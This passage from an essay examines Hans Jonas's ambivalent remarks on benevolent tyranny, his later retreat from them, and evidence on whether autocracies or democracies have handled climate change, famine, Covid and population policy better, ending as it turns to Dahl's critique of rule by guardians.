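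### Advice for a tyrant

Other readers have been less interested in condemning or defending Jonas. The philosopher Vittorio Hösle, whom Dinneen quotes, called the passage on Plato and Machiavelli "one of the most subtle texts in political philosophy" of the twentieth century. Readers can admire how much it fits into a few lines, including an objection to its own proposal, and still reject its politics.

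Pier Paolo Portinaro thought that Jonas's remarks on tyranny had the same ambiguity as Plato's relationship with the tyrant of Syracuse. According to the letters attributed to him, Plato sailed to Sicily hoping to turn the young ruler Dionysius II into a philosopher, and failed. The comparison suits Jonas, who condemned despotism but was still drawn to what a well-advised despot might achieve. But Plato, unlike Jonas, had an actual ruler to advise and could learn from the failure. Portinaro also heard echoes of Leo Strauss in Jonas's criticism of liberal democracy. Strauss, a political philosopher and for many years a friend of Jonas, argued that earlier thinkers had hidden their real views from most of their readers.

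Marianna Gensabella Furnari objected on principle, calling the noble lie a "self-contradictory solution" because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that should arise from freedom. One could reply for Jonas that the law forces negligent parents to feed their children, and that the children benefit whatever the parents feel. The imperative of responsibility is about the effects of actions, so people could comply with it under duress.

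However, Jonas also wanted to preserve the human capacity for responsibility. In Esprit's *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (1994), an interview from the last year of his life, he said that beings who can be responsible must at the very least make sure that this capacity, and the reason and free will it rests on, do not disappear from the world. A short emergency regime might leave the capacity intact, but a government that made every important decision for its subjects and lied to them about the purpose would probably weaken it over time. Furnari's objection is therefore serious, because Jonas expected that people would have to make sacrifices for decades.

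### What Jonas said after 1979

Jonas answered his critics in October 1987, when he accepted the Peace Prize in Frankfurt. In *Laudatio*, the speech in his honour, Spaemann (1987) argued that the conditions of human survival are not subject to a vote, but that people have to discuss them because nobody has privileged access to knowledge of them. In his own address, "Technik, Freiheit und Pflicht" ("Technology, Freedom and Duty"), Jonas said that people had taken his remarks about the threatening "spectre of tyranny" as a recommendation when he had meant them as a warning. He had meant that extreme situations leave no room for the cumbersome procedures of democracy, and that people must not let things get that far. He said that political freedom is historically rare and that people can forfeit it. Unlimited self-indulgence, he argued, would lead to a general bankruptcy in which freedom would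 be lost too.

This supports Dinneen's interpretation and is good evidence of how Jonas wanted people to understand him by 1987. It is weaker evidence of what he had meant in 1979, because his argument had changed. In 1979 he objected to democracy because voters put their present interests first. In 1987 he said he had meant that it was too slow for an emergency, a milder complaint that many democracies have accepted by writing emergency powers into their constitutions. He had also based the 1979 comparison on the assumption that people were already living in an apocalyptic situation. By 1987 he thought the extreme situation lay ahead and people could still avoid it.

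Jonas still worried about voters, and told his audience that majorities would not side with selfless long-term thinking of their own accord. But this time he looked for remedies within democracy. The first was for people with a conscience and expert knowledge to educate the public. They would come together from many fields, be free of any suspicion of self-interest, and could build up enough pressure of opinion that even the reluctant would have to yield. He added that he did not, "God forbid", mean charismatic leaders. These experts would hold no office and could only persuade, unlike the elite he had discussed in 1979, when he asked how it would get power.

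Jonas thought that persuasion would not be enough in the long run, and that the constitution had to secure whatever agreement persuasion produced. He said he was no expert in this field and was passing on an idea he had heard from others, which was to take new technologies with possibly irreversible effects on later generations out of the hands of the market. Legislators would have to give each one special approval, after a long moratorium and by more than a simple majority, and anything they had not expressly permitted would be forbidden. The constitution would then protect the community's basic duties to the future as it already protects individuals' basic rights.

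Jonas saw that this scheme would apply only to new and specific inventions and leave existing patterns of consumption alone. To change those, people would have to alter their whole way of life and the economy that depends on it. Jonas did not know how they could do this without causing some other disaster, such as mass unemployment, that would frighten them more than the distant one. He left the problem to economists. He expected the solution to require giving up some market freedom, but he thought political freedom could survive.

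Jonas's last hope was that smaller catastrophes would change people's minds. He believed that the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident and the dying forests of central Europe had done more to change them than any amount of preaching. He said the same in a 1993 collection of interviews, *Dem bösen Ende näher*, from which Nielsen-Sikora quotes his "certain hope" in education through catastrophes. The collection took its title from a 1992 interview in *Der Spiegel*, which appeared in English as *Closer to the Bitter End* (2002). In effect, Jonas now expected disasters to make people accept measures they would never have chosen, as he had expected dictators to do in 1979. But this works only if the disaster comes early enough, and slow damage may already be irreversible by the time anyone feels it.

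In *A Defence of Hans Jonas' Critique of Modernity and Ethic of Responsibility*, Coyne (2018) finds the political theory of the 1979 book "largely unpalatable", but argues that Jonas was later moving towards a republican view of citizenship and the state. Republicans in this sense believe that people are free when they govern themselves under laws that bind everyone, and that citizens have duties to the common good. Coyne thinks Dinneen is probably too generous to Jonas and Wolin's wholesale attack is misguided. Jonas's 1987 address supports Coyne's republican reading. In it, Jonas called self-limitation the first duty of all freedom, and said it becomes more pressing as people dominate one another less. He also held that political freedom places the new duty on every citizen, which is very different from what he wrote about elites in 1979.

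### After the fall of communism

When the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, their pollution became widely known. Jonas told Greisch and Gillen that this was one of the great surprises of his life. The interviewer for Esprit later said that Jonas had brought to light the advantages of totalitarian communism, and asked if he had changed his mind. Jonas objected to the wording, saying that he had weighed those advantages, which was different from bringing them to light.

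Jonas did admit that he had been wrong to think communist governments better placed in some respects because they could direct the economy and hold down consumption. In reality they had been incapable of it. They had polluted far more than the West, and he said he still did not really understand why. Part of the answer was in his own book, which described the weaknesses of central planning.

Jonas refused to conclude that democracy had therefore proved itself. With elections every four years, he said, voters care more about their jobs and incomes than about the future of the planet. He hoped democracy and the market would turn out to be the right system in the long run, but he thought nobody could be sure. Asked what would be better, he said he had no idea.

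Population growth was the hardest case for him. In 1979 he had praised China for curbing it. Speaking to Greisch and Gillen, he still insisted that growth must stop, with no more than two children per couple. He said that a democracy had only weak means to achieve this and that he had no acceptable solution, but he did not suggest compulsion.

In the same conversation, Jonas said that the Marxist utopia could lead to enormous contempt for human dignity, because an absolute goal seems to justify any means. He supposed that even Stalin had some great goal. Jonas thought his own goal, the survival of a humanity worthy of the name, was more modest and free of that danger. But his remark also applies to his own 1979 argument, because the survival of humanity is at least as absolute a goal as a classless society, and a ruler could use it to justify just as much.

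Esprit's interviewer suggested that people could protect nature only if they agreed on it freely, which made democracy a condition for success. Jonas called this an excellent argument. But the agreement would have to be worldwide and include rich and poor countries, and he did not see how to reach it democratically. He did not see an alternative either. He said he was perplexed and that an honest philosopher ought to admit it.

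### A warning with a condition

Jonas was warning people against tyranny, but he also thought they might have to accept it if they ignored the warning. The warning partly depends on that belief, because the prospect of tyranny is a reason to act now only if tyranny really would be the only way out left. Dinneen is right about Jonas's purpose, at least as Jonas later described it. Jonas's critics are right that he did not reject coercion in principle, and that in 1979 he took more interest in the methods of a good tyrant than a warning required. Wolin is wrong to treat that interest as the centre of Jonas's politics, because Jonas preferred free government before, during and after the comparison.

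Jonas later withdrew his judgement that communist governments were better equipped for the task and began to look for constitutional ways to restrain technology, though he still had doubts about voters. He never said that a free society should accept ruin rather than a dictatorship that could prevent it, but by 1992 he no longer knew of any dictatorship capable of doing so.

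## Have authoritarian governments handled long-term dangers better?

Jonas changed his mind about communist governments once he learned how much they had polluted. That does not settle whether autocracies in general handle long-term dangers better, because most were never communist, and China has changed greatly since he wrote about it. Other writers had made similar claims about the advantages of coercion before 1979, and researchers have since compared the records of many governments.

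### The claim in the 1970s

The American biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a small share of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless here, and pointed out that societies forbid bank robbery rather than ask robbers to be more responsible. He recommended coercion that a majority of the people affected had agreed to, as they do with taxes, and he wanted to extend it to the number of children people have. Jonas, by contrast, did not expect voters to give such consent.

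In 1976 Jonas cited the economist Robert Heilbroner's doubts about democracy. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), Heilbroner expected that when growth had to stop, people would fight over shares of a fixed income and representative government might not survive the strain. According to the Kirkus review of the book, he thought the richest fourth or fifth of American families would have to make sacrifices, and that poor countries might use nuclear weapons to force a redistribution. Gitlin reports in *Coping with the Future* that Heilbroner expected socialists to manage an economy without growth more easily at first, but saw no difference in the long run. Jonas was more interested in what an authoritarian government could do with its power than in whether one would emerge.

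Wolfgang Harich, an East German Marxist philosopher, openly recommended dictatorship. *Post-Growth Utopias from the GDR* (Amberger, 2021) describes his 1975 book *Communism without Growth?*, in which a World Economic Council would set quotas for all industrial products and individuals would live on ration cards. Harich wanted to keep the state permanently, whereas Marxists had expected it to wither away. He hoped people would submit voluntarily once they understood the ecological need, so he relied less on deception than Jonas's imagined rulers did. Harich had spent years in an East German prison for demanding reform. After 1989 he gave up the idea of an eco-dictatorship and looked for a democratic form of ecological communism.

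The American political scientist William Ophuls argued in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) that liberal democracy had developed in an age of abundance and would not outlast it. He expected people with ecological expertise, much like the elite in Jonas's book, to dominate a society that lived within its limits. But Ophuls preferred small, frugal communities, and he urged people to restrain themselves before a monstrous regime or nature forced them to. Jonas said in 1987 that he had meant something close to this.

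These views, usually grouped as eco-authoritarianism, outlived the Soviet Union. In 2010 the British scientist James Lovelock said "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while" (quoted in Shen 2024, *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*). If the eco-authoritarians are right, autocracies should adopt stricter environmental policies than democracies of similar wealth, and those policies should do more good. Nobody can test Jonas's version, in which the rulers are well informed and well meaning, because there is no sample of such governments. But anyone who proposes to suspend democracy has to expect something like the autocracies that have existed.

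### Climate policies and their results

Climate change is a good test, since the damage builds up slowly and falls largely on people who cannot vote yet. Lindvall and Karlsson (2024), in *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus*, reviewed 72 articles and book chapters that correlated measures of democracy with climate performance. Democracies tended to adopt more climate policies, laws and regulations. The evidence that they also cut carbon dioxide emissions more was weak, and growth, inequality, corruption and the mix of energy sources mattered more than the level of democracy. None of the 72 studies gave evidence that autocracies did better. A correlation cannot show that democracy caused the extra laws, but if autocrats had a large advantage, some of these studies would probably have detected it.

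The gap between laws and emissions has several causes. In a summary of the review published by Uppsala University, Lindvall and Karlsson explain that democracies often grow richer as they become more democratic, and growth raises emissions. Citizens seem able to soften this effect only in rich countries with little corruption. Where incomes are very unequal, many people oppose climate measures because they expect to bear an unfair share of the cost. Jonas had predicted this reaction, which is why he considered visible fairness indispensable.

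Comparing democracies with autocracies at one moment is risky because they differ in many other ways. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* (2025), Bernauer and Böhmelt instead followed 160 countries from 1991 to 2022 and examined what happened when a country became less democratic. They counted a period as backsliding if the country's score on a standard democracy index fell by at least a tenth of the index's full range. They then estimated how many climate policies the country would have adopted, and how much it would have emitted, if its institutions had not changed.

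Bernauer and Böhmelt found no detectable change in either the number of policies adopted or emissions per person. In their main model, backsliding countries adopted roughly 2 per cent more policies than expected, with a 95 per cent margin of error from about 6 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more. Emissions per person were about 0.5 per cent higher, with a range of 0.5 per cent lower to 1.5 per cent higher. The two were asking whether the loss of democracy does harm, but their result is equally a problem for eco-authoritarians, who would expect leaders to act more boldly if they had fewer voters to fear.

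This finding has limits. Bernauer and Böhmelt counted new policies, so they would have missed a government that kept its climate laws but stopped enforcing them. They also measured declines in democracy, and many of the countries affected had never been very democratic or did not become full dictatorships. Emissions depend on power stations and roads that last for decades, so a change of regime might not affect emissions until after the period the data cover.

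Democracies' better record at home is also partly an accounting effect. When a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, its own emissions fall and the exporter's rise. *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger, 2025) examined this effect in 161 countries between 1990 and 2015, using regressions that controlled for income and population. Highly democratic countries shifted abroad more of the emissions caused by their consumption than undemocratic ones did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among the more democratic countries, those that shifted a lot emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person at home than those that shifted little. Among the less democratic countries, the difference was about 0.75 tonnes.

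These findings are correlations from data that end in 2015, but they weaken any claim that democracies protect the planet better. They support a milder version of Jonas's complaint, since elected politicians have a reason to clean up the air their voters breathe but much less reason to care where polluting industries move. They do not strengthen the case for autocracies, which mostly receive the pollution because their governments or their people want the factories.

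Jonas's central assumption was that voters always put their present interests first. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, von Stein (2020) treated voters' priorities as variable and found that the effect of elections on environmental policy depends on what citizens want. The effect of civil liberties depends on who holds power in society, because industrial lobbies and environmental groups can both use the freedom to organize. She found only limited evidence that checks on a government's power slow environmental change. If these findings are right, Jonas was wrong to treat voters' short-sightedness as a fixed property of democracy, though he could fairly say that voters in many countries do not want restraint.

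### Why orders go astray

Shen accepts part of the eco-authoritarian case, agreeing that a small group of leaders who take climate change seriously and listen to scientists can make policy quickly, with less resistance from industry or the public. But the leaders must first have the right priorities, and Shen writes that China's leaders began to take the environment seriously in 2012.

The difficulty is getting local officials to carry out the policy. A central government can send inspectors, which is expensive, or rely on residents, journalists and campaigners to report factories that break the rules. People in democracies report violations more readily because they are less afraid of the consequences. Autocrats therefore often know less than elected leaders about what their officials are doing, and have to make up for it with inspections. In one wave of Chinese inspections, the authorities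 penalized 29,000 businesses, detained 1,527 people and held more than 18,000 officials to account.

Shen considers these campaigns effective against ordinary pollution. Carbon emissions have been harder to control, because inspectors need honest measurements to know whether a firm has cut them. China opened a national market in emission permits in 2021, and the environment ministry then reported that some contractors hired to check firms' figures had knowingly helped to fabricate them. Jonas thought a dictatorship's leaders could count on a reliable administration to carry out their decisions. Shen's account suggests that an administration becomes reliable partly through complaints from people outside it, whom dictators usually silence.

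### Soviet secrecy

The Aral Sea in Central Asia was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton, knowing that the lake would shrink, and by 2007 it had lost about nine-tenths of its area. Dust from the dry bed carried salt and farm chemicals over the surrounding towns. The planners had the power and much of the knowledge that Jonas wanted in a government, but their priority was growing cotton. The fishermen who lost their living had no way to remove the planners from office.

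Soviet officials also hid damage that would have been easy to report. Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, Soviet fleets killed about 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere but reported only about 2,700 to the International Whaling Commission. Other governments used these figures to set catch limits, and scientists could not understand why the whales were not recovering. Russian biologists published the true numbers in the 1990s.

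Harich's own country, East Germany, behaved in the same way. According to Amberger, its leadership spent hardly anything on the environment in the 1970s, saying it would be restored after the victory of socialism. In 1982, when East Germans were breathing some of the dirtiest air in Europe, the government made environmental data secret. This secrecy helps explain why the state of Eastern Europe surprised Jonas so much after 1989.

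Secrecy also undermines his hope that small disasters would educate people. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989, so the public learned almost nothing from it that might have prevented the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. After Chernobyl, the government made no public announcement for almost three days, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

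### China's birth restrictions

Jonas had some reason to praise China's population control. During the 1970s officials pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children, and the average number of children per woman fell from almost six to fewer than three. No democracy of comparable size had achieved a similar fall.

In 1980 the government went further and began limiting most urban couples, and many rural ones, to one child. In 1983 alone, medical teams performed about 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Many parents wanted a son, and by the early 2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, mostly because women aborted female fetuses.

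Chinese officials have credited the country's birth restrictions with preventing 400 million births. The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Yong Cai rejected that figure in 2015, because most of the fall in China's birth rate came before the one-child limit and birth rates were also falling in other Asian countries as they grew richer. The economist Amartya Sen compared China with Kerala, an Indian state with elected governments and many educated women. In 1979 women in Kerala had 3.0 children on average, against 2.8 in China. By 1991 the average had fallen to 1.8 in Kerala, without a one-child rule, and to 2.0 in China.

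Kerala is one unusual state, and nobody knows how China would have developed without the policy. Still, the evidence suggests that much of the suffering the Chinese leaders imposed was unnecessary for stopping population growth. Jonas also wanted that growth to stop, so by his standard they had the right goal, and they had even taken scientific advice. Computer models by Song Jian, a missile engineer, had projected more than four billion Chinese by 2080 if women kept having three children each, though women were already having fewer at the time.

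The government was also slow to notice that circumstances had changed. In the early 1990s, birth rates fell below the level needed to replace the population, but the one-child limit remained until the end of 2015. The population began to shrink in 2022, and the government now pays parents to have children. India used compulsion for a much shorter time. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, and officials sterilized about eight million people in a single year, often by force or threats. She called an election in early 1977 and lost, and the sterilizations were among voters' main grievances.

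### China's clean energy

China's recent energy policy is the best evidence that authoritarian governments have handled long-term dangers better. In 2024 China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power and 80 gigawatts of wind power, more than the rest of the world combined. It passed its 2030 target for total wind and solar capacity six years early. Chinese firms make more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and their low prices have made it cheaper for other countries to give up fossil fuels. The government kept supporting these industries as they went in and out of favour, without the risk that an election would bring a hostile party to power. Fine-particle air pollution also fell by about 40 per cent between 2013 and 2021.

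An eco-authoritarian can reasonably say that no democracy has built so much so fast. But China also started building about 95 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, the most since 2015, and it emits almost a third of the world's carbon dioxide. In Shen's figures, the share of global emissions from 13 authoritarian countries rose from 28 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2020, mainly because of China's growth. Some of those emissions came from making goods for customers in democracies. Shen concludes that a country's ability to cut emissions in industries such as steel and cement depends more directly on its level of development than on its type of government.

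Jonas wanted a government that could make people live with less, but China's solar build-out gave the country jobs, exports and more electricity. Chinese leaders have been much more cautious about imposing hardship. In the winter of 2017, officials in the north banned coal stoves before there was enough gas to replace them. Homes and schools went cold, people complained online, and within weeks the environment ministry let the worst-affected places burn coal again. The decision was sensible, and an elected government would probably have made the same one. The solar build-out shows that an autocracy can pursue a long-term industrial plan, which is useful against climate change, but it is poor evidence that autocrats can demand sacrifices for decades.

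### Restraint by democracies

Some elected governments were already restricting a profitable technology for the sake of the distant future in 1979, when Jonas doubted that they would. In 1974 two chemists working in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and by the end of the decade the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned most of those containing the gases. No one had yet observed the damage, and British scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985.

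Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of these gases, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The United States Senate approved it unanimously. Governments have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

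Phasing out ozone-destroying gases under the Montreal Protocol was easier than what Jonas had in mind. Only a few companies made the gases, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and consumers hardly noticed the change. Autocracies, including the Soviet Union, also joined, so the treaty does not show that only democracies can cooperate. But democracies led, and they accepted a cost before anyone had proved the danger. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they and private investigators traced much of the increase to factories in eastern China. The Chinese government, alerted by foreigners to violations its own inspectors had missed or kept quiet about, cracked down, and emissions fell.

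The British Parliament went further in 2008. With only a handful of members against, it passed a law that obliges future governments to meet a series of falling limits on emissions. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, and its emissions are about half what they were in 1990, though it now imports many goods it used to make. The law is weaker than the constitutional limits Jonas proposed in 1987, since a simple majority can repeal it.

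Some failures fit Jonas's description of democracy exactly. Canadian ministers kept the catch limits for northern cod too high through the 1980s, partly because coastal towns depended on the fish. In 1992 they had to close the fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The stock had not fully recovered thirty years later.

### Famine, Covid and false reports

Sen gave the best-known argument that a free press makes governments act. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work, he observed that no functioning democracy with regular elections and a relatively free press had ever suffered a major famine. There is almost always enough food for a determined government to feed the people at risk. Leaders who face elections have a strong reason to do so, and they can learn from newspapers where people are going hungry. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943,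 and none on that scale after independence.

China had the worst famine in history between 1958 and 1961, after the government forced peasants into communes. Sen estimated that close to 30 million people died. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and no newspaper could contradict them. At the height of the famine, the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did, and it kept taking grain from starving villages. No famine in a democracy has come close to China's in scale, but critics of Sen point to hunger deaths in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both poor countries with elected governments. Whether these cases count against him depends on how one defines a famine and a functioning democracy.

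Sen limited this claim to famine. Ordinary malnutrition and poor health care do not make headlines the way starvation does, and India tolerated them for decades. He and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's death rate in normal years was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its famine. This is a serious problem for defenders of democracy, because the dangers Jonas feared most build slowly, more like malnutrition than famine. A free press protects people against slow harms only if somebody draws attention to them and voters care.

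The Covid pandemic showed how false reports distort comparisons of this kind. Many early researchers thought autocracies had coped better. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2024 article, says most of the literature supports an "efficient autocracies hypothesis", which holds that such governments could lock people down more easily. Their official death tolls were lower. But a government can refuse to record deaths as Covid more easily than it can hide that far more people than usual have died. Researchers therefore turned to excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year.

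The apparent advantage then largely disappeared. *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) found that autocracies had a larger average gap than democracies between excess deaths and official Covid deaths, and concluded that their advantage probably existed only in the official figures. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) likewise attributed the much higher official tolls of democracies to underreporting by autocracies. According to the Policy Center for the New South's *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count*, Russia had more than six times as many excess deaths as reported Covid deaths in 2020, whereas France had 15 per cent fewer.

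Democracies misreported too. Karlinsky and Shayo, in *Manipulation of Information in Times of Crisis*, estimated that about half of the governments they studied gave false figures for 2020 and 2021. Together these countries reported 5.08 million Covid deaths, when the real number was about 12.47 million. A lack of tests or doctors did not explain most of the gap. Misreporting was worse where institutions did little to restrain the government, but also in countries that held elections during the pandemic, presumably because leaders wanted to look competent. As Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* notes, Karlinsky and Shayo did not claim to have shown what caused the misreporting. Undercounting can also be unintentional. In the United States, according to Newser's *More Than 150K Early COVID Deaths Were Uncounted* (2026), researchers estimate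 that officials missed up to 155,000 deaths on top of the 840,000 they recorded in those two years.

Excess mortality is only a partial remedy, because it relies on governments to publish how many people die, and the most secretive ones can stay out of the comparison. China is the hardest case to judge. It kept the virus out of most of the country for almost three years, which saved many lives, though democracies such as New Zealand and Taiwan did the same for long periods. China dropped its controls in December 2022, when many old people were not fully vaccinated. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five weeks, while outside estimates of deaths that winter run from one to two million.

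The same bias affects environmental research. If autocracies underreport pollution, comparisons based on their own figures make them look cleaner than they are. Satellites and air sampling now reduce this problem for many gases, but they help less with past pollution or toxic waste in the ground.

### Dangers that strike once

In nearly all these cases people could see the harm before it was complete, and governments had time to change course. This favours democracies, because much of their advantage lies in correcting mistakes after people complain. They may lose that advantage if the first disaster leaves no chance to correct anything. Voters cannot punish a government for a catastrophe that kills them, so elections give leaders less reason to prevent one. Speed might then matter more, and an autocrat with good information could act on a warning while a parliament was still debating it.

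But an autocrat would still need to be warned of the danger. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told colleagues about a new illness like SARS. He died of Covid a month later. Punishing people who report bad news does the most damage at the start of an emergency, so this weakness of autocracies matters at least as much in a sudden danger as in a slow one.

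Averages are also a poor guide to this type of danger. If one laboratory or army could cause an irreversible disaster, the worst government would matter more than the average one. The average across 160 countries is more useful for carbon emissions, because every tonne does about the same harm wherever it comes from. China's rulers presided over both the deadliest famine in history and the largest expansion of clean power, and giving a few leaders that much freedom makes both kinds of outcome possible. We can learn little about which governments are safest from the fact that none has yet ended civilization, because nobody would be left to record such a failure.

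Weapons programmes are the nearest thing to direct evidence. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Soviet leaders then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979, the year Jonas's book appeared, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

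Democracies have an advantage here only to the extent that their citizens know what the state is doing, and military secrecy can remove much of that advantage. The American public learned of the atomic bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. In December 1949 the operators of the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military experiment, and the people downwind did not find out until 1986.

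## Could well-informed, well-meaning rulers be found and kept that way?

Jonas saw advantages in tyranny only if the tyrant was well informed and well meaning, and in 1979 he put off the question of how such people would come to power. Despite the record of past autocracies, Foster (2026), in *The Dangerous Honesty we Can No Longer Avoid*, argues for "ecological epistocracy" (epistocracy is rule by those who know most). He thinks it would have to be so new that we might learn little about it from earlier authoritarian governments.

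But some difficulties come from holding power that nobody can take away, so a new kind of ruler would face them too. Somebody would have to choose these rulers and, later, their successors. The rulers would need truthful reports from people who fear them. They would also have to keep wanting the right things for decades and notice when they were wrong.

### The case for guardians

Political theorists call rule by a qualified minority "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined the idea in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He gave a condensed version, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), as a lecture in Santiago while Chile was a military dictatorship. Dahl admitted that brutal and incompetent regimes had misused the argument for guardians, but he thought democratic ideas would also look poor if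 judged only by their abuses.

He chose nuclear weapons because the case for rule by guardians is strongest there. Few subjects are as complicated, and no other decisions could hurt as many people. He had also doubted for decades that democracies controlled these weapons well. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy.

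A piece of eighteenth-century mathematics makes the guardians' case more exact. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose that each of *n* voters, *n* being odd, decides independently and has the same chance *p* of being right. The chance that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

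where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters the figure is about 99.9 per cent.

Defenders of democracy like to quote this result, known as the jury theorem, but it also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Jonas feared something of this sort. If the question is whether to accept hardship now for people who will live in 2200, and every voter leans a little towards the present, a higher turnout makes the wrong answer more likely. Eleven guardians without that bias, each right 70 per cent of the time, would reach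 the right answer by majority vote about 92 per cent of the time.

### Shared mistakes

The guardians are right 92 per cent of the time only if they judge independently. People who trained at the same academy, read the same briefings and owe their careers to the same leader tend to make the same mistakes. If all eleven always followed one member, they would be right 70 per cent of the time. If they did so on half of all questions, they would be right about 81 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right only 55 per cent of the time.

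Voters copy each other too. If all 101 followed one newspaper on half of all questions, and it was right 55 per cent of the time, their majority would be right only about 70 per cent of the time. Either form of government therefore does better when people can form and express their own opinions. Jonas noticed that this happens more readily in a free society.

The guardians' individual accuracy is also an assumption. Dahl cited a review by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, who had looked at studies from many fields and found hardly any in which experts predicted much better than laypeople. Dahl also gave examples from nuclear planning. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both happened, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting a return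 to single warheads. As late as 1982, the centre responsible for warning of a missile attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

Experts make some of the same mistakes as everybody else. Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option. When they described the same two programmes by the number who would die, most people chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. A government of specialists would be prone to the same error, and whoever wrote its briefings could influence its decisions through the wording.

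Dahl's deeper objection was that many of these questions have no expert answer. He imagined two strategies. The first has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came it would kill almost everyone in the United States. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of the population. A physicist can estimate the deaths, but the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable and for whose sake. Jonas's rule for gambles with humanity's existence was a moral conviction, and a weapons expert has no special authority on moral questions. The jury theorem applies to such choices only if they have a right answer.

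### Choosing them

Dahl thought guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and what he called virtue, the settled will to pursue the public good. Examiners can reliably test only the technical knowledge. Dahl saw no reason to think that the officials who made American nuclear policy had unusual moral ability, and suspected that their work might even weaken it. He also doubted that any single discipline prepared people to govern. He suggested asking anyone who claimed otherwise to set out policies in a dozen fields, and letting specialists in each field mark the answers.

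It is also unclear who would choose the rulers. If ordinary people could recognize the wise, they could elect them. An existing elite could choose its own recruits, but the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people in authority tend to promote those who believe what they are told and respond to their influence. In his view, they rarely see that someone who defies them may be more valuable, so they select mediocrities.

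Researchers have since found that some people do have better judgement than others. In forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run for American intelligence from 2011, a small group of volunteers consistently beat the rest. This gives some support to the case for guardianship. But the organizers identified these people by scoring their predictions, mostly about events less than a year away, and nobody can score forecasts about the year 2200 in time to use them to choose rulers now.

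Singapore has probably come closest to selecting rulers on merit. The same party has governed since 1959 and recruits heavily among scholarship winners and senior officials. The government is planning coastal defences against rising seas over the next hundred years. But Singapore is a single city, and its rulers are not guardians in Plato's sense, because they face elections they could lose, even if the opposition competes at a disadvantage.

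### Frightened subordinates

Rulers who can dismiss or imprison anyone will hear what their subordinates think it is safe to tell them. Each official softens bad news a little before passing it up, and it may be good news by the time it reaches the top, as happened during China's famine. Dahl counted this distortion among the standard failings of authoritarian government. Even if a kindly ruler promises not to punish officials who report bad news, they cannot be sure that the promise will hold or that their immediate superiors will respect it, and a single punishment may be enough to silence the others.

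Dictators know about this problem and try to get round it. According to Egorov and Sonin (2024), they hold elections partly to gather information and discipline officials, without giving voters a chance to replace the dictator. Higashijima argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that a dictator who rigs the vote loses much of the information it could have given him, while one who counts honestly may not win by the margin he wants. He can get better information only by accepting some risk to his position. Elected leaders also surround themselves with flatterers, but their opponents have a strong reason to find out what has gone wrong and tell the public.

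### Keeping their aims good

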